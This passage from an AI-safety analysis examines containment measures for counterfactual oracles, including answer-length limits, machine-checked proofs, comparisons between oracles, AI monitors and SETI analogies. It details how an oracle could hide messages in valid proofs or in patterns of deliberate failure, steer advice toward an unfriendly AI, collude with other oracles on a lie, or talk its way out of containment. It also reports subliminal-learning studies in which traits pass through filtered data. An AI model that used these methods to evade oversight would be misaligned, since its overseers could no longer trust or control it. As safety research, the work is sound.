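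Answers chosen from short lists can combine into a longer message, like the series of yes-or-no answers described earlier. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, two five-bit answers from lists that the operators consider safe together form one of 1,024 messages that nobody has checked.

### How little is left to ask

Wei Dai objected that differential privacy would rule out many things people want from a counterfactual oracle, including all of his own entries. He did not think counting panicked messages would be very useful.

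The definition shows how strong this objection is. If a share s of the notes has at most k bits of influence, all the notes together have at most k/s bits, because replacing the whole list takes 1/s times as many steps as replacing the hostile part. The printed answer therefore can't carry more than k/s bits of information about the notes, however many the oracle samples.

With a hostile share of 10% and an allowance of one bit, k/s is ten bits, enough to pick one item from a list of about a thousand. At a share of 1%, it is a hundred bits, which is about one sentence of English prose at very roughly one bit per character. A thousand-word forum post, like the ones Wei Dai wanted to predict, would need a hostile share below about one in 6,000, and even that is optimistic because k/s is only an upper limit. Anyone that confident about the future could instead sample one note and read it, at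 a risk of one in 6,000.

The entrant replied to Wei Dai that noise does less harm if the mistakes it causes are mostly minor. The entrant's general method gives each alternative answer a probability that shrinks by 1% for every step away from the correct one. This fails if people simply want to read the notes, because wrong texts vastly outnumber right ones and nearly all the probability goes to nonsense. It works better if there are few possible answers and the number of steps between two of them reflects how much harm confusing them would do.

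The entrant's example was a trading rule that stays profitable even if some of the price forecasts are fake. To put numbers on it, suppose the hundred notes are forecasts, and five trading plans would make money under 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 of them. A program picks a plan at random, with probabilities proportional to

2^(score / 20).

Ten hostile forecasts can then at most double the probability of any plan. The divisor is 20 rather than 10 because a fake forecast can raise one plan's score while lowering the others'. The program picks the best plan 52% of the time, the second best 26% and the worst 3%. A firm could tolerate those odds, but a page of research with half its words replaced would be worthless.

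The entrant recognized that in a market, the firm that assumes the lowest chance of an unfriendly AI wins. If a rival firm assumes that only one forecast in a hundred is hostile, it can use 2^(score / 2), and its program picks the best plan 99.9% of the time. It will beat the cautious firm month after month. If ten of its forecasts are hostile, they have ten bits of influence, and the rival's profits may not show this before an AI uses it. The other firms then have to match the rival's assumption or lose their clients, even though everybody shares the danger.

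A different entry in *Contest* suits a small allowance better. The oracle's only output is when to deliver one fixed alert. A year-long research program might use this alert as a warning to stop, keeping the useful results obtained by then. After an erasure, the researchers enter the date on which they wish the alert had come, and the oracle's loss is the squared difference between that date and its own. If the chance of takeover is 1%, an AI can move the oracle's date by less than four days. A date within a year carries 8.5 bits, and a time exact to the second would carry 25. The operators should therefore let the alert arrive only on the first of a month, which leaves fewer than four bits.

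According to the entry, for the alert to work, people have to recognize the danger by the end of the episode and still be in contact with the oracle. If the research leads to a takeover before then, either the AI enters the date or nobody does, so such an alert mainly warns of dangers that people would survive.

### What a short list still lets through

A program can also delete nearly all of an oracle's long answer before people see it. In one contest entry, an oracle ranks a million experiments by how much practical knowledge each would yield. A program picks three at random, people perform them, and a panel ranks the results. The oracle earns its reward if its ranking of those three matches the panel's. People see only how it ranked the three and the names of its top ten, listed in random order.

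The full ranking could carry about 18 million bits, while the part that people see carries about 180. Shuffling the ten names removes 22 bits that their order could have held. The entry also notes that people could run the three experiments before switching on the oracle. This would be safer, since no future AI could reward the oracle by changing results that the panel had already recorded.

The ten favorites are the weak point. The chance that any of them is among the three tested experiments is about one in 33,000, so an oracle with some other motive could list any ten experiments it chose and barely reduce its expected reward. People would then perform those experiments.

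Checking each item on a list doesn't remove the milder problem described earlier, in which an oracle avoids recommending the action that would stop an unfriendly AI. The comment that raised this problem was about a contest entry called "Consequentialist", where people list several courses of action, carry out the one that the oracle picks, and later have judges score the consequences. The oracle can steer people away from the action that would stop the AI even if every action on the list looks sensible and its answer contains no hidden message.

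This distorts the advice more when the options are close in quality. Suppose plan A would stop the AI and earn the oracle a score of 0.90, while plan B would earn 0.50 from the judges. If the AI wins before the judges have scored B, it gives the oracle a 1 instead. The oracle then prefers B only if B gives the AI more than an 80% chance of winning in time. If the judges would have given B 0.88, a 17% chance is enough. The oracle will usually still reject a terrible plan, but it may decide between two good ones in the AI's favor, which is where people most need advice.

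With the same number of bits, a hostile oracle can do more or less harm depending on how many of the plans let the AI win. Suppose only one plan in eight does. A random choice would give the AI a 12.5% chance of winning, and the oracle could raise that to certainty. If instead only one plan in eight stops the AI, a random choice already gives the AI an 87.5% chance. The oracle then adds little to the danger, but the group doesn't learn which plan could have saved it.

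Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against questions like the choice between plans A and B, because B becomes the best answer only when people read it and carry it out. Questions about existing facts are safer, because reading the answer doesn't change the facts. In another contest entry, for example, the oracle names a type of bug and a location in a piece of software, and experts search for the bug there. An oracle expecting a reward from an AI might still pass over the bug whose repair would keep that AI out, but experts can finish such a search within days, and the AI would have to win before then.

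## Having machines check answers that no person reads

Reducing an answer to a few bits discards most of its information. Some entrants in *Contest* hoped to keep long answers whole and have a machine, rather than a person, check them.

### Answers that a program can use directly

Some answers are hard to find but easy to verify. One entrant's example was the password to a forgotten bitcoin wallet. The oracle receives the wallet's address and produces a password, which a program pastes into the wallet without anyone reading it. If the wallet opens, the owner pays the operators a share of the money. Armstrong accepted this as a low-bandwidth entry, even though the oracle can choose from a huge number of passwords, because people see so little of what it produces.

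When an oracle is asked for a password, the correct answer already exists, so a future AI cannot write it. A program can also score the oracle's answer within seconds, which leaves an AI almost no time to take over and reward the oracle. The main remaining danger is that training may have given the oracle lasting aims of its own.

Such an oracle could still send information by failing on purpose. If it receives a hundred wallet addresses, it can choose which wallets to open. Bitcoin's public ledger shows which wallets were emptied, so the pattern can carry up to 100 bits even if the program deletes every password.

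A commenter asked why the operators couldn't try every password on a list themselves. The entrant replied that there would be no list, so the oracle would have to break the wallet's cryptography or work out how its owner thinks. The second method might require giving the oracle much of the internet, which the entrant considered risky.

Passwords bring in money but no knowledge, so a more useful request is for a program that takes a description of a mouse's cancer and treatment and estimates how long the mouse will live. A checker tests the program on records of 100 mice with known lifespans, and a future AI can't change how long those mice lived. Shorter programs score higher, which stops the oracle from submitting a copy of itself. But good estimates for 100 mice don't show what the program will do with other inputs, and people would want to use it on other mice.

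### What a valid proof can hide

A formal mathematical proof doesn't have this weakness, because a simple program can check that each line follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. One entrant proposed asking an oracle to prove famous conjectures, having a second oracle check the proofs, and publishing them for money. Gurkenglas pointed out that the checker needn't be an AI, since it only has to apply the rules of logic.

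The entrant assumed that a valid formal proof couldn't contain a hidden message. Armstrong replied that he could easily write a valid proof that did, by adding unnecessary steps and lemmas (intermediate results). A checker shows that the theorem is true, but not why the oracle chose this proof from many valid ones.

Suppose a proof has 200 places where the oracle can choose between two ways of continuing, and every combination is valid. Its choice among the 2²⁰⁰ possible versions conveys 200 bits, or about forty letters. The order of the lemmas can carry even more, about 525 bits for a hundred lemmas that don't depend on each other. A published proof may have many readers, and one commenter imagined an accomplice searching it for instructions in return for some reward.

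Before anybody sees the proof, a program can remove part of this freedom by renaming the variables in a fixed order, deleting lemmas that the conclusion doesn't use, and sorting the rest. But the main argument still involves choices, and Armstrong thought unnecessary steps would be hard to identify if the oracle rewrote that argument to use them.

It is safer for the machine to delete the proof after checking it and print only that the theorem is true. The oracle can't make a false theorem pass, so it can only choose whether to supply a proof, which is one bit per theorem. Mathematicians would lose the explanation, but the result might be enough for an engineer who wants to know whether a design meets a formal specification.

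Machine checking relies on the checker having no bugs. If the checker accepts one contradiction, an oracle can prove anything from it, and an oracle rewarded for accepted proofs has a strong reason to look for one. One entrant suggested using several checkers, perhaps picking one at random. If the oracle has found a bug in one of five, a randomly picked checker will accept its false proof a fifth of the time. Requiring all five to accept the proof would be better, since the false proof then fails unless they share the bug.

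### Accepting only the shortest proof

Gurkenglas proposed accepting only the shortest proof of a theorem. Another participant suggested putting all possible proofs in a fixed order and always demanding the first. Together, these rules prevent the oracle from choosing which proof to send, even when several are equally short. It can only supply the required proof or withhold it.

Showing that a proof is the shortest possible is hard. If the proof language has ten symbols and the submitted proof is 100 symbols long, there are about 10⁹⁹ shorter texts to rule out. Gurkenglas would have the oracle also prove that no shorter proof exists. A simple program would check this second proof and then delete it, so no person would see any message it contained.

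The second proof could be far too long to produce or check. No known method always keeps such proofs to a manageable length, and most complexity theorists suspect none exists. The operators might therefore have to reject many good proofs because the oracle couldn't show they were the shortest.

A participant suggested running several oracles and keeping the shortest proof any of them finds. An oracle that pads its proof would then lose to one that doesn't. But if none of them finds the shortest possible proof, the winner may still have had some choice about what to write.

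A proof can be dangerous even when the oracle cannot choose which proof to give. A commenter in the same discussion mentions the Curry–Howard correspondence, under which a proof can be read as a program, and warns that the proofs of some theorems might be harmful. If people ask for a proof that a program with certain abilities exists, the shortest proof may contain that program.

### Comparing several oracles

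Another entry in *Contest* relies on agreement between oracles. The operators build a random number of them, each from a different random starting point, and tell them nothing about the outside world. They all try to prove the same theorem. A program shows people the proof only if every oracle produces the same text, and otherwise deletes everything. The entrant reasoned that honest oracles would agree, while dishonest ones would each lie differently.

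But honest oracles would hardly ever agree on a long proof. If two of them independently make the 200 free choices described earlier, the chance of identical proofs is one in 2²⁰⁰. Comparing oracles therefore works only for questions with one acceptable answer, such as a number or the shortest proof. But an oracle can't hide a message in the only acceptable answer, so comparing oracles adds little when the operators can verify the answer.

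Lying oracles may also agree with each other. One participant pointed out that there might be a single most profitable lie, just as there is a single best true answer. The participant thought it reasonable to expect liars to disagree more often than honest oracles, but impossible to prove that the difference would be large enough to measure. Oracles that can trade with each other, as described earlier, could also settle on the same lie. A different entry proposes rewarding oracles partly for matching each other's answers, in the hope that honesty would be the easiest way to coordinate, but this would also reward them for telling the same lie.

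In cousin_it's version of the problem, comparison doesn't help at all, because honest oracles that forecast the same hostile note will agree.

### Warning signs

Machines could also check for signs of an unfriendly AI in the world where the text is written. In the proposal described earlier, a computer simulates that world and returns an error instead of the text if a simulated alarm goes off. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 1% and the alarm detects 90% of takeovers. About 0.1% of the sampled texts that get past the alarm would then be hostile. The AIs that avoid detection may also be the best at writing a harmful message. As with the other precautions, the alarm gives little protection to a group that asks for the most probable text.

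The errors could be useful even if the group never reads a text. The group could run the simulation a thousand times, delete all the texts and print only the number of errors. With the figures above, there would be about nine errors. As with the count of panicked notes, unfriendly AIs could change this number by only about ten, so the count would give the group a rough idea of the danger before it decided whether to read anything. But a count of zero could mean that there were no takeovers or that the alarm missed them all.

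An ordinary trained oracle doesn't simulate the world in this detail, so the operators have no simulated alarm to inspect. They could ask the oracle to forecast what a real alarm's log will contain after an erasure, but an AI that had taken over could falsify the log.

Wei Dai's suggestion of treating a predicted failed attack as a warning has a different weakness. Let a be the chance that somebody attacks the oracle's scoring system, and f the chance that the attack fails. The oracle learns only from periods whose records survive, so it gives a failed attack the probability

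w = a × f / [1 − a × (1 − f)].

If there is a 20% chance of an attack and one attack in ten fails, w is about 2.4%. Readers who believed that half of attacks fail would infer from that value of w that the chance of an attack was just under 5%. The warning gets weaker as attackers get better, and an AI whose attacks never failed would produce no warning.

### Messages from extraterrestrials

A commenter on Armstrong's analysis compared the future AI's message to a radio attack from another civilization, except that the message travels through time instead of space. People involved in SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, have debated the threat of such radio attacks in some detail.

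The physicist Richard Carrigan's *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004) raises the possibility that alien code could infect our computers. Some people argued that it couldn't, because our computers work in too idiosyncratic a way. Carrigan wanted to test that argument and find ways to decontaminate signals. In a later paper, quoted in Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006), he warns that a message could be so large that nobody could see what it was for.

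In *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis*, a rebuttal that the SETI League (2005) publicised, Leech argued that alien code would be harmless. The senders would have to guess, without feedback, how the receiving program arranges its memory and which instructions its processor can run. Leech treated these guesses as random and put the chance of any one attempt succeeding at about one in 10²⁰⁰⁸.

This does not protect against an AI in our own future, which could study our computers and test its code on the machine that will receive the note. Its main difficulty would be that the oracle has to predict the result, as it does when the AI tests drafts on people.

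A comment on the Centauri Dreams article describes a threat that doesn't require the sender to know how our computers work. A message could explain how to build a different kind of computer and then supply a program for it that is too complicated to inspect. People would run the program because they wanted what it offered. The commenter inferred that well-meaning senders would keep their messages simple. An oracle's operators can enforce simplicity by accepting only short, plain text.

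*Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (Hippke and Learned, 2018) also distinguishes simple messages from complex ones. People can print a simple picture or plain text on paper, so only its meaning could do harm. A larger, more complex message needs a computer. If it is compressed, for example, the instructions for unpacking it are code that somebody has to run. Even TeX, a system for typesetting formulas, is a full programming language.

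Carrigan suggested analyzing messages on isolated computers. Hippke and Learned argue that isolation wouldn't be enough, because people would still talk to whatever was running on the computer. They imagine a message containing an AI that claims to be a galactic library. People run it on the Moon, with fusion bombs ready to destroy it. It offers a cure for cancer in return for slightly more computing power, or appeals to a guard whose daughter is dying. The public learns about it, and a movement forms to demand its release. Hippke and Learned conclude that the AI will eventually escape as long as there is some chance of escape in each period.

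That conclusion assumes that the AI keeps running. If the chance of escape is 0.1% a day, the chance that the AI has escaped is about 97% after ten years but only 3% after a month. The argument also assumes that conversation is the only reason to run the experiment. A machine that checks a proof and prints "valid" gives people a useful result without letting the message's author talk to anyone.

An oracle's operators have some advantages over astronomers. Many people might receive a signal from space, so nobody could be sure of containing it. The operators can keep the oracle's answer in one data store until a program deletes it, and they can fix its length and format in advance.

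Hippke and Learned end by encouraging people to read an alien message anyway, because they consider the risk very small and the possible benefit very large. That advice doesn't apply to an oracle's most probable note, which could be almost certain to be hostile even when a takeover is unlikely.

### Letting an AI read instead

The operators could also have an AI read the answer and report only whether it is safe. In *Contest*, the entrant who proposed comparing oracles included an oracle that only looked for hidden messages in proofs. Somebody asked how this oracle could be trained without running a dangerous one to supply examples. Researchers could hide messages of their own, but the AI would learn to detect only messages like theirs. Text can also compromise a machine that reads it. Wei Dai acknowledged this risk for the model that would score his predicted forum posts.

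A more elaborate entry uses a "meta-oracle" that reads the code of other oracles and reports whether each is safe. Other AIs generate safe and malevolent oracles to test it on, and no person reads or runs the test oracles' code. The entrant hoped that enough tests would raise confidence in the meta-oracle's next verdict to 99.999%. About 300,000 tests without an error would give 95% confidence that it is at least 99.999% accurate, but only for oracles like those in the tests, and only if the AIs that generated them labelled them honestly.

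Experiments with language models show how much a filter can miss. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a phenomenon they called subliminal learning, in which one model acquires another's traits from data that seem unrelated to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as cats.
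2. The teacher continues lists of random-looking numbers.
3. A program discards any reply that contains anything except numbers in the required format.
4. Researchers train a "student", which starts as the same base model, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student to name its favorite animal, and it often says "cat".

Cloud and colleagues found this consistently in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but less reliably in models whose weights are public. Nief and colleagues reproduced it in the public models Qwen and Gemma, but not in Llama 3.1. In their experiments, the effect appeared only with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. It disappeared when training could change all of a student's weights, so Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect was an artifact of LoRA.

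Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. Students with the smallest LoRA add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for students whose weights could all change. But with 500,000 lists, the preference also transferred strongly to students whose weights could all change. This is good evidence that LoRA isn't necessary, and it suggests that a dataset that seems harmless in a small experiment could have a strong effect at a larger scale.

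The effect can still be fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the training data began with a standard introduction telling the student that it was ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves, the teacher's favorite, in 97.9% of its answers when the test began the same way, but in only 0.9% when the introduction said it was Qwen.

Cloud and colleagues claimed that number lists transfer a trait only if the teacher and student share a base model, but Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. They also describe a related effect called phantom transfer. The teacher has a preference for something, such as the United Kingdom, and answers ordinary requests. An AI judge that knows the preference removes any answers that show even subtle signs of it. The student still acquires the preference, sometimes even when its base model differs from the teacher's. Later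 studies found faint traces of the preference in the data that people and AI judges could often identify, so the original judge had missed detectable evidence.

Most of this research concerns harmless preferences, but Morgulis and Hewitt's *Subliminal Steering* (2026) notes that subliminal learning has also passed on misalignment.

These students changed because researchers trained them on the data. An AI that only reads a note keeps the same weights, so it wouldn't acquire the author's traits this way. The risk arises if developers train an AI on an oracle's predictions, which they might do without anybody reading them. A single note is probably too short to have much effect, since the experiments used thousands of examples. For the traits to transfer, the oracle would also have to reproduce the author's statistical habits closely.

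If developers trained a model on a large body of predicted text, the shared-base condition would protect it only if the future author came from a different base model. An AI that takes over within a few months might well be descended from a model that people already use. It is unclear how much the effect would weaken with further training. Choosing a student from an unrelated family of models would reduce the risk but not remove it, because there is weak transfer between different base models.
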